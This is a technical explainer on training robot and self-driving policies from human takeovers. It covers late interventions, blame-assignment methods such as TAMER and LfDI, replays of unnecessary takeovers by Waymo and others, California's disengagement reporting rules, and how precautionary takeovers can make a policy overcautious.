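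Suppose a policy that acts ten times a second is driving a car along a straight road. At step 41 the road begins to bend gently to the left. The car would follow the bend if the policy turned the wheel 2 degrees, but the policy keeps the wheel straight and the car drifts towards the right-hand edge. The operator is slow to notice and takes over after step 60, two seconds into the error. By then the car needs 10 degrees of steering to stay on the road.

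HG-DAgger copies the 10-degree turn at the edge of the road but gets no example from step 41, where 2 degrees would have been enough. After retraining, the policy will probably still miss the start of the bend, run wide, and then swerve once it reaches the states in which the operator acted. More rounds of training won't fix this unless somebody takes over sooner. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu et al.) describes a robot that veers off its path while the operator waits until just before it hits a tree. The robot learns to avoid trees but may keep leaving the path.

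### Which steps get the blame

The other harm affects methods that use a pre-takeover window. EIL, for example, marks the steps in the window as bad and the policy's other steps as good. The table shows the labels for the 60 steps before the takeover with a window of 5 steps and with one of 30.

| Steps | What the policy did | 5-step window | 30-step window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | drove correctly | good | good |
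| 31–40 | drove correctly | good | bad (wrong) |
| 41–55 | missed the bend | good (wrong) | bad |
| 56–60 | missed the bend | bad | bad |

With the short window, 15 of the 20 faulty steps count as good driving, including the moment when the policy first failed to turn. With the long window, all 20 count as bad driving, but so do steps 31 to 40, when the policy was holding the wheel straight on a straight road. A 20-step window would suit this takeover but not one where the operator reacts after 8 steps or 35.

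Other runs will cover the same straight road without a takeover, so those steps will be labeled good. But when a step has both labels, EIL's loss is smallest when the step's cost is exactly B, the threshold between good and bad, no matter how many good labels there are for each bad one. Holding the wheel straight then looks worse than any action with a cost below B. In practice, a neural network won't settle at exactly B, and the more common label will have more influence during training, but the mistake doesn't disappear.

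Fixed windows are still used with much larger models. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025), which trains vision-language-action models, labels the actions in the K steps before each takeover as undesirable. RLIF avoids choosing a window by letting its penalty spread backwards through the learned values. However, *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) reports that RLIF's results also get worse when simulated takeovers come a fixed number of steps late.

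### Spreading feedback over past actions

Researchers had to deal with delayed human feedback before they trained policies on takeovers. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a method in which a person watches a program act and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. The program learns to predict this feedback for each action and chooses the action with the highest prediction. If it acts several times a second, it has taken other actions by the time the trainer presses a key, so it has to work out which action the trainer meant.

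TAMER divides the feedback among recent steps according to how likely each delay is. If f(x) is the probability density of a delay of x seconds, a step that began tᵢ seconds ago and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds ago receives the credit

$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

In one of Knox and Stone's two tests, a simulated car had to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. The car acted about every 0.15 seconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that people took between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds to respond, with every delay in that range equally likely. The most recent step therefore got none of the credit, the step before it got 25%, and the two before that got 37.5% each. Cars trained by 19 people did better on average over their first five attempts than cars trained by a standard reinforcement learning method. The test did not include TAMER without the credit rule, so it doesn't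 show how much the rule helped.

For the late takeover in the bend, the same distribution would assign a quarter of the blame to each of steps 55 to 58. The error began at step 41, 14 steps before step 55. The distribution describes how long people take to press a key after they have seen something they like or dislike, but an operator may not have seen the problem for the first second and a half. A longer distribution would reach step 41, but it would also assign some blame to steps on the straight road.

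Researchers still don't agree on which delay distribution to use. The review *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) says the best choice is unclear and largely unexplored, and that developers often use a uniform distribution based on average human reaction time. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024), which trained programs on spoken feedback, used TAMER's rule with a gamma distribution, whose long tail allows for occasional slow responses.

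Feedback can also travel back too far. Teegavarapu and colleagues give the policy a reward bonus for every step that the operator drives, to encourage it to explore behaviour like the operator's. Ordinary reinforcement learning would pass this bonus back to earlier states. If the operator drives 20 steps after the bend, each with a bonus of 1, and the discount factor is 0.99, the bonuses add up to about 18 when discounted to the start of the takeover and about 15 when discounted to step 41. Training would then reward the policy for missing the bend, because missing it brings in the operator. Teegavarapu and colleagues avoid this by training two value estimates. One uses only the task reward. The other adds the bonus to the step being scored but takes the value of everything afterwards from the first estimate, so the bonus stays with the operator's steps. They found this separation essential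 for stable training.

### Backdating the correction

TAMER changes who gets the blame for an error, but a policy that has been told its steering was bad still needs to know what to do instead. Bi, Dhiman and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Interventions using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning*, addressed this by rewriting the log. Their method, Backtracking, goes back M steps from the takeover to an action that it assumes was right, and replaces the policy's actions in between with a gradual transition to the operator's first action. If the transition is linear, the new action j steps before the takeover is

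$$\tilde a_{t-j} = a^*_t + \frac{j}{M}\,(a_{t-M} - a^*_t)$$

where a*ₜ is the operator's action at the takeover and a₍ₜ₋M₎ is the policy's action M steps earlier.

In the bend, this would replace the straight wheel with a turn that grows towards 10 degrees, which is closer to what the policy should have done. It also supplies corrections for states the operator never drove in. But M is another fixed window. With M = 5, the transition starts at step 56, when the policy was already steering wrongly, so the log still contains a straight wheel in the first part of the bend. With M = 30, step 40 gets 3 degrees of left steering while the road is still straight. Even with the right M, the rewritten steering may be too sharp because the final action is a sharp emergency turn.

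Bi and colleagues' other fix splits the policy into two levels so that it depends less on the exact moment of the takeover. The upper level predicts where the car should be k steps later, as a compressed description of the scene, and the lower level chooses the steering and braking to get there. A late operator takes a different route from a prompt one for the next second or so, but both may well reach the same place in the lane soon afterwards, which makes that place a better training target than the steering.

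Choosing k involves a compromise, because a more distant goal is less affected by the delay but harder for the lower level to reach. Bi and colleagues tried goals between 0.25 and 3.75 seconds ahead in a realistic driving simulator and got the best results at 1.25 seconds. A car trained with both repairs drove further between takeovers than one trained with either alone or with neither. The expert in these tests combined a steering program with a person, so the delays were not purely human. Bi and colleagues also ran Backtracking on a one-tenth-scale truck among pedestrians. The truck needed less new data from round to round, but there was no comparison to show that Backtracking was the reason. They describe their approximation of what the expert wanted as a heuristic and call for a more principled one.

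### Learning where the error began

Zhu and colleagues' method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), replaces the fixed window with a learned estimate of which steps were at fault. It starts from a model of the operator. Each step has a cost c*(s, a), which only the operator knows, and the operator takes over when the total over a recent window of w steps exceeds a threshold α:

$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t} c^*(s_i, a_i) > \alpha$$

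Suppose each step in the bend has a cost of 0.1. An operator with a threshold of α = 0.45 takes over at the fifth faulty step, and one with α = 1.95 at the twentieth. If the policy suddenly swerves, at a cost of 3, both take over immediately. A higher threshold therefore delays the response to small errors more than to large ones. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people step in more after progress has stalled than after a single bad action, which gives some support to a trigger that adds up errors over time.

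The model treats Ben, who tolerates a drift, and Carla, who hasn't noticed it, the same way, giving both a high α. That is reasonable for slow errors, where they produce the same log. It fits sudden errors badly, because under the formula Carla would react immediately to a swerve even while she is still looking in the mirror.

The developer cannot observe α, so LfDI asks the operator for it after the takeover. The answer can wait until all the driving is finished, and it takes the form of a level from 1 to 4:

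1. The policy has made a minor mistake, such as slowing slightly.
2. It has made a significant mistake that would cause a crash within ten steps, or it has slowed down a lot or missed a clear chance to complete the task.
3. It is in a critical state and will fail unless the operator acts immediately.
4. It has already crashed, or the operator has taken control too late to prevent the failure.

Zhu and colleagues chose a coarse scale because people are poor at giving exact numbers. Its levels describe how bad the situation had become, which is easier to judge afterwards than exactly how much time had passed.

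#### The comparison rule

LfDI then compares pairs of driving segments of equal length. If segment i ended in a takeover and segment j did not, and i's threshold was at least as high as j's, then i must have had the higher total cost:

$$c^*(\sigma_i) > \alpha_i \ge \alpha_j \ge c^*(\sigma_j)$$

The first inequality holds because the operator took over in segment i, and the last holds because the operator let segment j continue. For example, a segment that ended in a level-3 takeover was worse than an uninterrupted segment from a drive with threshold 2. If the takeover was at level 1 and the uninterrupted segment came from a drive with threshold 3, the rule can't rank the two segments, because an inattentive operator may have let a larger error pass in the second drive.

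A neural network learns a cost c(s, a) for each step such that the totals agree with these comparisons. The probability that it assigns to segment i being the worse one is

$$P(\sigma_i \succ \sigma_j) = \frac{e^{C_i}}{e^{C_i} + e^{C_j}}$$

where C is the sum of the learned costs in a segment. Training raises this probability for every pair that the rule has put in order.

In the example, steps 31 to 60 form a segment that ended in a takeover. The network could produce this segment's high total by assigning cost to either the straight road or the bend. Assigning it to the straight road would also raise the totals of the many uninterrupted segments with the same kind of driving, so the comparisons lead the network to assign more of the cost to the bend. LfDI also treats the early part of the error more fairly than EIL does. Steps 26 to 55 contain 15 faulty steps and no takeover. EIL with a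 5-step window would label them all good, whereas LfDI infers only that their total (1.5) is lower than the total that prompted the takeover (2.0).

The rule depends on knowing the operator's threshold even in segments without a takeover. Operators can report how late they took over, but an operator who missed an error completely, and whose car recovered by itself, has nothing to report. The developer may then assume a lower threshold for that segment than the operator really had.

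#### The noisy-expert loss

Comparisons alone leave the costs too loosely determined. Adding the same amount to the cost of every step changes both totals equally and leaves the probability as it was, so the comparisons can't show which actions cost nothing. LfDI fills this gap with the operator's own driving, which it assumes to be free of error. It adds random noise ε to the operator's action a* and trains the network to predict a cost equal to the size of the noise:

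$$L_{\text{expert}} = \big(c(s,\, a^* + \epsilon) - \lVert\epsilon\rVert\big)^2$$

If the operator turned the wheel 10 degrees and the noise is 3 degrees, the cost should be 3. This sets the zero point and scale of the costs. The measure is crude near the edge of a road, where turning 7 degrees may put the car in the ditch and turning 13 may only be uncomfortable, but both get a cost of 3.

The policy then trains on two goals. In the states where the operator drove, it copies the operator's action. In all states, including those with no correction, it tries to choose actions with a low learned cost. The second goal could teach the policy to turn at step 41, where it has no example to copy. Zhu and colleagues warn that costs that are too high would make the policy conservative.

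### How well the repair works

Human experts supervised three driving tasks in a simple two-dimensional traffic simulator: travelling along a busy four-lane highway, crossing a roundabout and making a left turn across traffic. Zhu and colleagues gave the experts a target threshold that rose as the policy improved, to imitate growing trust, and asked them after each takeover how late it had really been. Without any prompting, experts also sometimes failed to react in time, waited to see whether the car would recover, or took control when a crash was already unavoidable.

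The table gives the share of test runs that ended in a crash, off the road, or on the wrong side of the road. In the "direct comparisons" method, an expert compares pairs of recorded segments and makes at least as many comparisons as there were takeovers.

| Method | Highway | Roundabout | Left turn | Highway speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 2.23 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 2.34 |
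| Direct comparisons | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 2.30 |
| Noisy-expert loss alone | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 2.18 |
| EIL | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 2.77 |

EIL drove fastest on the highway but never finished a run safely. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the steps it labels "good", which make the learned cost too optimistic when takeovers come late. They first tried labelling everything outside a 5-step window as good, and also tried labelling all 30 steps before a takeover as bad, but both gave poor results. In the version they tested, they labelled only steps more than 30 before a takeover as good. However, EIL did better in the roundabout than HG-DAgger, which doesn't use these labels, so late takeovers don't always make the labels worse than none.

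Caution doesn't seem to explain why LfDI's policy was safer. On the highway, it drove about 5% slower than HG-DAgger's but travelled 82% further in the time allowed, because it crashed less. The policy trained on the noisy-expert loss alone drove even more slowly and crashed far more often. In the roundabout, LfDI completed 72% of runs and HG-DAgger completed 61%. On the left turn, the two completed about the same share, with only a small difference in crashes. Other simulated cars there often collided and blocked the road, which limited what any policy could achieve.

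Part of LfDI's advantage on the highway came from additional data. Zhu and colleagues also let the policy drive without supervision and automatically labelled each failure as level 4. LfDI can learn from these runs, but HG-DAgger can't, because nobody corrected the driving. Without these runs, LfDI's failure rate was 0.50, still well below 0.85. Without the noisy-expert loss, it was 0.99.

The operators' reports also mattered. When Zhu and colleagues replaced them with the target thresholds, the failure rate rose from 0.34 to 0.58, so nearly half of the improvement over HG-DAgger disappeared. Most logs from cars on the road include no such reports, which would leave a developer with even less to work with. Favaro's simulator study suggested that drivers' memories may not be reliable either. Having a reviewer assign the levels from a recording, or calculating them from the time to collision,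 might work better, but Zhu and colleagues tested neither.

#### The cost of delay

The clearest test of delay itself used Humanoid, a simulated human-shaped robot. People found it too difficult to control, so a program with an expert policy supervised it. With this program, Zhu and colleagues could collect datasets of equal size that differed in how late the takeovers came, and train HG-DAgger on each.

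| Delay in the dataset | HG-DAgger's reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4165 | 194 |
| Average | 3714 | 310 |
| High | 3343 | 323 |

Since the datasets were the same size, the loss of about a fifth of the reward can't be due to late operators supplying fewer corrections. With 150 takeovers at high delay, LfDI reached 3863, which closes about 63% of the gap between HG-DAgger's high-delay and low-delay results. This assumes the two experiments used equal amounts of data, as HG-DAgger's almost identical high-delay scores suggest. LfDI's lead over direct comparisons (3739) was well within one standard deviation. So a developer who can get operators to react sooner should probably do that first.

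All of these results come from simulation. The driving results involve real human delays, but the paper doesn't report how many people supervised or how consistently they used the four levels. The operators also faced no danger and could take as long as they liked over their reports. In Humanoid, the program's delay came entirely from a higher threshold, so the experiment tests tolerance like Ben's. A program that reacted a random number of steps late would be more like Carla.

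### Are late takeovers useful practice in recovering?

Zhu and colleagues consider whether late takeovers could help train a policy, and their Humanoid results count against it, at least for datasets in which most takeovers are late. The idea is reasonable, because policies trained on clean demonstrations fail when they have never seen a recovery, as the first DAgger experiment showed with a racing kart. A late takeover shows the policy a recovery from states that a prompt operator would never let the car reach.

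Results from experiments with real robots are more mixed. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), operators supervised a robot arm on four tasks: picking up a banana, folding a towel, putting a carrot in a pot, and putting a lemon in a drawer. In one condition, the operator watched the arm and stepped in when an error occurred or seemed likely. In the other, a headset displayed the policy's planned path for the next 1.5 seconds, so the operator could step in before the error.

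They then trained policies in two ways. One copied the corrections, as HG-DAgger does. The other, called PHIL, also used the movements that the policy proposed but did not carry out while the operator was in control. PHIL trained the policy to prefer the operator's movement to its own proposal from the same state. (PPL, the driving method that also shows predicted paths, applies the operator's action to states that the car never reached.) The table shows success rates averaged over the four tasks, with 100 trials per average. Each policy had five supervised episodes. In the mixed condition, three of these used ordinary supervision and two used the headset.

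| Training | Ordinary supervision | Mixed | Early, with headset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying corrections | 37% | 52% | 40% |
| Preferring corrections (PHIL) | 31% | 12% | 54% |

With copying, early corrections had no clear advantage and the mixture did best on every task, which fits the idea that a policy benefits from seeing both how to avoid an error and how to recover from one. With PHIL, early corrections did best on every task and the mixture did worst, even though it contained some of the same early data. Jiang and colleagues don't explain why, and with so few episodes the result needs repeating. The headset may also have helped operators make better corrections as well as earlier ones, so the differences may not be due to timing alone.

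Training on reactive data also led the robot to make more recovery movements when nothing had gone wrong. Jiang and colleagues counted these movements in successful runs and found them about ten times as common after training on ordinary corrections as after training on early ones. This is probably because late corrections begin with a recovery, so a policy trained on many of them learns to treat recovering as a normal part of the task. A car trained this way might pull back sharply towards the middle of the lane when it was already safely inside it.

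The corrections may not be very good examples either. Teegavarapu and colleagues scored about 40,000 human-controlled steps against a strong reference policy and found them worse than both that policy's actions and people's ordinary demonstrations. Taking control often failed to improve the robot's position. Some of the gap arises because people do the task differently, such as grasping an object from the left when the policy had learned to grasp it from the right. But a person rescuing a robot from an awkward pose also starts from a worse place than one demonstrating the task from the beginning.

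Researchers who value recoveries tend to collect them on purpose. *RaC* (2025), a method for long robot tasks, requires the operator to bring the robot back to a familiar state and then demonstrate the step it got wrong. *RaC* reports that operators without such a rule seldom produced a good balance of recoveries and corrections.

*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) goes further and tells operators not to help after a severe deviation. The operator completes the task for the robot in the first three to five episodes. After that, a robot that has gone badly wrong explores within safety limits until time runs out, and the operator gives another full demonstration only after five failures in a row. This can work because the robot learns by reinforcement from whether it completes the task, so it can learn from a failure without a takeover. A policy that learns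 mainly from takeovers would get no signal that those attempts had failed.

A later takeover can be more useful than an immediate one. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared takeover times using a simulated expert and equal amounts of expert data. Success on a drawer task rose from 42% with immediate takeovers to 78% when the expert waited until step 80, because early takeovers filled much of the data with movements the robot had already mastered. The best moment to take over was shortly before the part the robot couldn't do, which an inattentive operator will hit only by accident.

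Developers can collect recovery examples more safely by adding noise to an expert's demonstrations, or by starting a robot slightly off course in a test area and having an alert operator bring it back. The log then records when the disturbance began, information that is missing from a late takeover on the road.

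## How many takeovers in test driving were unnecessary

Operators sometimes take over when nothing has gone wrong or is about to. A raw log doesn't separate these takeovers from necessary ones, so someone has to work out what the car would have done if the operator hadn't taken over.

### Replaying the log

Waymo does this in simulation. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe the procedure:

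1. The simulator starts from the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover. It runs the software that the car was using at the time on the recorded sensor data, and calculates where the car would have gone over the next few seconds.
2. It compares this path with the recorded movements of everyone else on the road. If the car never overlaps with anybody, the replay counts as free of contact.
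3. If there is an overlap, a model of human behaviour replaces the other road user's recorded movements from the takeover onwards. It gives that person a response time and a limited ability to brake or swerve.
4. The simulator checks for contact again. If there is any, Waymo estimates the severity from the speed and angle of the impact and from what the car hit.

Waymo needs the third step because other people responded to what the operator did. In Schwall and colleagues' example, the car starts to slow down for a pedestrian near a crossing. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and returns to the original speed. In the replay, the software stays in control and slows the car, and the vehicle behind, still following its recorded path, runs into it. In reality, the driver behind would probably have braked.

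The operator in this example took over because the policy was too cautious. A training method that treats every takeover as a sign of danger would teach the policy to be more cautious, which is the opposite of what the operator meant.

### What a replay can miss

Waymo's behaviour model gives one response to each situation, although real drivers vary. Suppose that in one kind of takeover, 95 out of 100 drivers behind the car would have braked in time. A simulated driver with a typical response time would brake in time in every replay. Replays of 200 such takeovers would therefore show no collisions, although about ten would have happened without the takeovers. If only 40 out of 100 drivers would have braked in time, the simulated driver would always brake too late, and the replays would overstate the danger. Since most takeovers probably carry a low risk, the replays seem more likely to understate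 the danger. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that their replays can be wrong in either direction. They suggest giving each outcome a probability, which would be more realistic but more complicated.

The result of a replay sometimes depends on an assumption about how another driver would react. In one replay, a vehicle came towards the car at night on the wrong side of the road. The simulated car braked to a stop, and the other vehicle hit it at 29 miles per hour. Waymo had assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react, but a driver who reacted normally might have avoided the collision.

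The replay also uses the behaviour model only when the first check finds an overlap, so it can miss harm that the takeover prevented. Suppose an operator brakes and sounds the horn, and a child who was about to step into the road stays on the kerb. The replay keeps the child on the kerb, as recorded, and the simulated car drives past without contact. The takeover then looks unnecessary, although the horn may have kept her out of the road.

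Contact is also a narrow test of bad driving. Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer, gives the example of a car that would have missed a pedestrian by an inch. Most people would want that takeover to count as necessary. Waymo says it looks for near misses when it analyses takeovers, but Schwall and colleagues' published figures cover only contacts. A check for contact also misses passengers' discomfort and traffic violations that hurt nobody.

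In March 2026, Seegert and colleagues published 30 disengagements, and the expert who reviewed the logs judged six of the takeovers unnecessary. In three others the car had misread a red light, and in eight it was stuck, usually behind parked vehicles. These 11 faults would probably not have led to contact, so a replay that checked only for contact would classify at least 17 of the 30 takeovers as unnecessary, nearly three times as many as the expert did.

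Seegert and colleagues also include a class for takeovers in which the system misbehaved for a while but would probably have recovered by itself. These takeovers were precautionary, but the driving before them was still faulty and should not be labelled acceptable. A developer needs to assess both whether the takeover prevented harm and whether the policy was driving properly.

Log reviews are also limited because the reviewer doesn't know what the operator saw or feared. Seegert and colleagues suggest interviewing operators or having them record a short explanation at the time. Either would have been particularly useful for the six apparently unnecessary takeovers, which Seegert and colleagues attribute to a lack of trust without having asked the drivers.

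Another problem is that the company that built the car usually runs the replay. Schwall and colleagues worked for Waymo, and Waymo's models of other road users are proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis with, say, a slower driver behind the car. Waymo also has an interest in the result, because it compares collision rates from such replays with those of human drivers when it decides whether a system is ready for use (*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, 2020). It checks the simulator's assumptions about its own car with tests on closed courses, but these don't show how a stranger on a public road would have reacted. Schwall and colleagues did publish the type and severity of every contact they found, with diagrams of the most serious ones.

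### Google's and Waymo's results

Google's first disengagement report to California, which covered late 2014 and most of 2015, listed 69 takeovers that drivers had made for safety. Google replayed them and found that the car would have hit something in 13 cases (19%) and nothing in the other 56. The count doesn't show how severe the contacts would have been.

Waymo's later figures are more detailed. In 2019, its cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona, with an operator at the wheel. Schwall and colleagues found that 27 takeovers prevented contact with another road user, and that in more than 99.9% of takeovers the car would have avoided contact anyway. They don't give the total, but since 27 is less than 0.1% of it, there must have been more than 27,000 takeovers, or at least one every 226 miles on average.

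They graded severity from S0, where they expected no injury, to S3, where critical injuries were possible. The severity figures cover 29 simulated contacts because they include two real collisions that happened after the operator took over and would have been moderately worse without the takeover.

| Severity | Simulated contacts |
|---|---|
| S0: no injury expected | 16 |
| S1: at least a 10% chance of a minor or worse injury, no airbag deployed | 8 |
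| S1, with an airbag deployed in at least one vehicle | 5 |
| S2 or S3 | 0 |

The most severe case was close to S2. A vehicle turned left across the simulated car's path, and the car could slow by only 12 miles per hour before the impact. Schwall and colleagues warn that 6.1 million miles is too little driving to estimate how often S2 and S3 collisions happen, so the zero in the table is weak evidence that they are rare.

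Schwall and colleagues count every switch out of automated driving, whatever the reason, and say that only a tiny fraction had to do with safety, so these results don't mean that Waymo's operators were overcautious 999 times out of 1,000. If one takeover in 100 was related to safety, for example, up to 10% of the safety-related takeovers would have prevented a contact. Google's 69 cases were already filtered, because California required companies to report only certain disengagements. Waymo's rate in California for the same year was about one disengagement per 13,200 miles, nearly 60 times lower than the minimum rate implied for Phoenix. The roads were different, but much of the gap probably comes from differences in which disengagements were counted.

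Depending on the source, the share of unnecessary takeovers could be 20% (Seegert and colleagues' review), 81% (Google's replays) or over 99.9% (Waymo's). A developer can't use any of these as a general correction for safety labels, because the share depends heavily on which takeovers are included and what counts as harm. Waymo also chooses operators with good driving records, trains them in defensive driving and monitors them for drowsiness, so owners supervising their own cars may well take over for different reasons.

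A takeover can be necessary even when the policy broke no rule. Nearly all of Waymo's real and simulated contacts involved a mistake by another road user, such as a lorry driver who failed to stop at a stop sign. But in the 27 takeovers, the operator avoided a contact that the software would not have, so the policy had a better action to learn.

### What the reports to California contain

*Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), from the US Department of Transportation, examined a much larger set of takeovers, but with far less information about each. It covers the 14,778 disengagements that companies reported to California for 2022 and 2023. On average, drivers initiated 86% of them. Some of these drivers disengaged as a precaution, because they had been told to do so if they had any doubt about safety.

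The reports lack the detail to show how many of those doubts were justified. California let companies describe each disengagement in their own words, but only 4% of the reports had a distinct description, and companies used the same wording for about 27 disengagements on average. An earlier study that Khan and colleagues summarise had to discard about 147,000 of nearly 160,000 disengagements because two companies described every human takeover only as "operator takeover".

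Apple alone filed 73% of the reports for 2022 and 49% of those for 2023, so the statewide figures may largely reflect how Apple instructed its drivers and completed its forms. Companies also defined a reportable disengagement differently. According to Khan and colleagues, Waymo left out takeovers if its simulations showed that nothing bad would have happened. A company that reported every doubtful takeover would look worse than Waymo even if its cars drove equally well.

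Khan and colleagues sorted the descriptions by cause, partly to make future reports more consistent. They attributed about 24% of the disengagements to prediction, meaning the system misjudged what other road users would do, and 21% to planning. The scheme has categories for unknown causes and for drivers who switched off the system by accident, but none for drivers who took over because of a doubt that proved unfounded. If a driver wrongly feared that the car had misjudged a cyclist, the takeover could be counted as a prediction failure, and a policy trained on these categories would learn from it as if the system had made that mistake.

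### Why taking over when in doubt can be right

An operator who follows the instruction to take over when in doubt will make many unnecessary takeovers, but the instruction may still be sensible. Let p be the probability that the car will crash without a takeover, H the harm of the crash, and c the cost of an unnecessary takeover, such as a delay or a lost stretch of test data. If a takeover reliably prevents the crash, it is worthwhile when

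$$pH > (1-p)c, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{H+c}$$

If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary takeover, the operator should take over whenever the risk of a crash is above about 0.1%. At that limit, 999 out of 1,000 takeovers will be unnecessary, even though each was the right decision.

The table uses invented numbers to show what this means for a whole test programme. The operator meets 10,000 doubtful situations. The risk of a crash is 0.2% in 9,000 of them, 2% in 900 and 50% in 100. The last two columns give the total loss from crashes and unnecessary takeovers, counting each unnecessary takeover as 1.

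| Lowest risk at which the operator takes over | Takeovers | Share needed | Crashes not prevented | Cost if a crash costs 1,000 | Cost if a crash costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 10,000 | 0.9% | 0 | 9,914 | 9,914 |
| 2% | 1,000 | 6.8% | 18 | 18,932 | 2,732 |
| 50% | 100 | 50% | 36 | 36,050 | 3,650 |

The operator who waits for even odds has by far the highest share of needed takeovers, but also lets 36 crashes happen. When a crash carries a penalty of 1,000, the most cautious operator does best by a wide margin, even though fewer than one in 100 of that operator's takeovers is needed.

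However, if the harm of a crash is set at only 100, the best operator is the one who takes over at a risk of 2%. That might apply to a slow robot that can only break a plate. Unnecessary takeovers can also do more harm than a short delay. An operator who brakes sharply in traffic may cause a rear-end collision, which raises c and makes waiting a better choice.

Operators can therefore be doing their job well even if only a small share of their takeovers are needed, but those takeovers are poor safety labels if used unchecked. An operator has to act on a small probability of danger, whereas labeling the situation "unsafe" means treating the danger as certain. A developer can keep the cautious instruction and decide on the label later, after a replay or a review. Waymo does something similar, according to Schwall and colleagues. It analyzes each takeover, and its engineers change the software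 if the replay reveals something to improve. They also keep the situation as a test for future versions.

### How public counting rewards waiting

Companies that tell their drivers to take over when in doubt also report more disengagements, unless they filter them before reporting. In the table, the most cautious operator would report 100 times as many disengagements as the one who waits for even odds. When California published the counts every year, the press and investors could treat a low number as a sign of progress.

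Koopman argues that this gave companies a reason to make testing less safe. A company that told its drivers to take over quickly would look worse than one that told them to wait longer. His example is a driver who lets the car run a red light late at night because no one is around and a takeover would raise the company's rate. Counting takeovers also rewards companies for driving easy miles, such as laps of an empty block at four in the morning. A company that starts testing in the rain, or trains its drivers to be more careful, may see its rate rise even though it is making good progress.

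Koopman doesn't claim that companies did this on purpose. He expects commercial pressure to influence borderline decisions, which seems plausible, but his examples are hypothetical and don't measure how much the published counts delayed takeovers. Khan and colleagues found that companies told drivers to disengage if they had any doubt, which would encourage earlier takeovers. But drivers given that instruction may also know that their employer wants a low count.

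A company can try to protect cautious drivers by reporting a takeover only when a replay shows that it mattered, as Waymo did. The driver then has no reason to wait, but the pressure shifts to the people running the replay, who may decide that a close call was harmless. Koopman raises this objection himself, with his example of the pedestrian and the inch.

Khan and colleagues instead propose giving every company the same list of causes and asking for details such as the traffic situation and the weather. This would make the reports more informative and easier to compare, but it would still reward companies for a low count. Koopman recommended that regulators stop requiring disengagement reports and measure the safety of road testing more directly, for instance through crashes.

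### California's new rules

California has now dropped the reports. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced on 28 April 2026 that it had adopted new rules for automated vehicles (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV accepted the industry's argument that disengagements often happen for routine or discretionary reasons and don't necessarily indicate a system failure.

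State documents differ on what the old rule covered. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives a narrow definition, under which a takeover counted if the technology had failed or if safe operation required the driver to take control immediately. The California DMV writes that companies had to report any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. These different readings may help explain why companies counted different things.

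For tests with a driver, companies must now report takeovers every month, but only those in which the driver responded to a system failure. The rules define a system failure as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Companies must give the time, the place and a plain-language description of the cause, using set categories such as software, hardware, weather and the actions of other road users. They have 120 days from the rules' effective date to set up this reporting.

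This removes much of the penalty for caution, because a driver can take over when in doubt without adding to the public count if the system was working properly. But the company still has to decide whether the system was working properly. The definition is also unclear about cases where every component works as designed but the policy misjudges a cyclist. One company might call that a failure to drive reliably, while another might see no malfunction. That takeover could be among the most valuable for training, since it concerns the policy's judgement and not a broken sensor.

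Another of the new reports, on hard braking, depends less on anyone's opinion. Companies testing automated vehicles must report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour, defined as a drop in speed of at least 3 metres per second with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. The California DMV changed its original threshold partly to avoid counting harmless manoeuvres, since hard braking can also be the right response to a hazard. Braking counts only while the automated system is driving, so if a cautious operator takes over before the car brakes, there is nothing to report.

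## How early takeovers make a policy overcautious

A test driver who takes over whenever there is any doubt will often take over from a car that was driving safely. If the developer trains on those takeovers without checking them, the operator's caution can get into the policy in three ways:

- The developer attaches a penalty to every takeover, and the policy learns to stay away from safe states in which operators tend to step in.
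- The developer trains a classifier to recognise danger from past takeovers. It learns the operators' false alarms along with the real dangers, and then blocks safe actions.
- The policy copies what the operator did after taking over, such as braking hard for a parked van that the car would have passed safely.

Researchers have tried each of these with human operators, but their experiments mostly measured whether the policy succeeded or how far it got without help. The clearest demonstrations of overcaution come from experiments with simulated supervisors.

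### The cost of avoiding a safe aisle

A warehouse robot can reach a shelf through a narrow aisle or by a longer way round. The aisle saves time worth 0.5, a takeover costs 1, and nobody takes over on the long route. The robot would never hit anything in the aisle, so every takeover there is precautionary. If the operator steps in on a share q of the passes, the aisle's value compared with the detour is

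$$0.5 - q$$

If the operator steps in on 60% of passes, the expected value of using the aisle rather than the detour is −0.1, so the best policy is to take the detour every time. If the operator steps in on 10%, the value is 0.4, and the robot should use the aisle. The aisle is equally safe in both cases, so the first operator's robot wastes time worth 0.5 on every trip.

This calculation assumes that the developer rewards the robot for saving time. Under RLIF, which has no such reward, the aisle's value would be −q, so even rare takeovers would make the detour look better.

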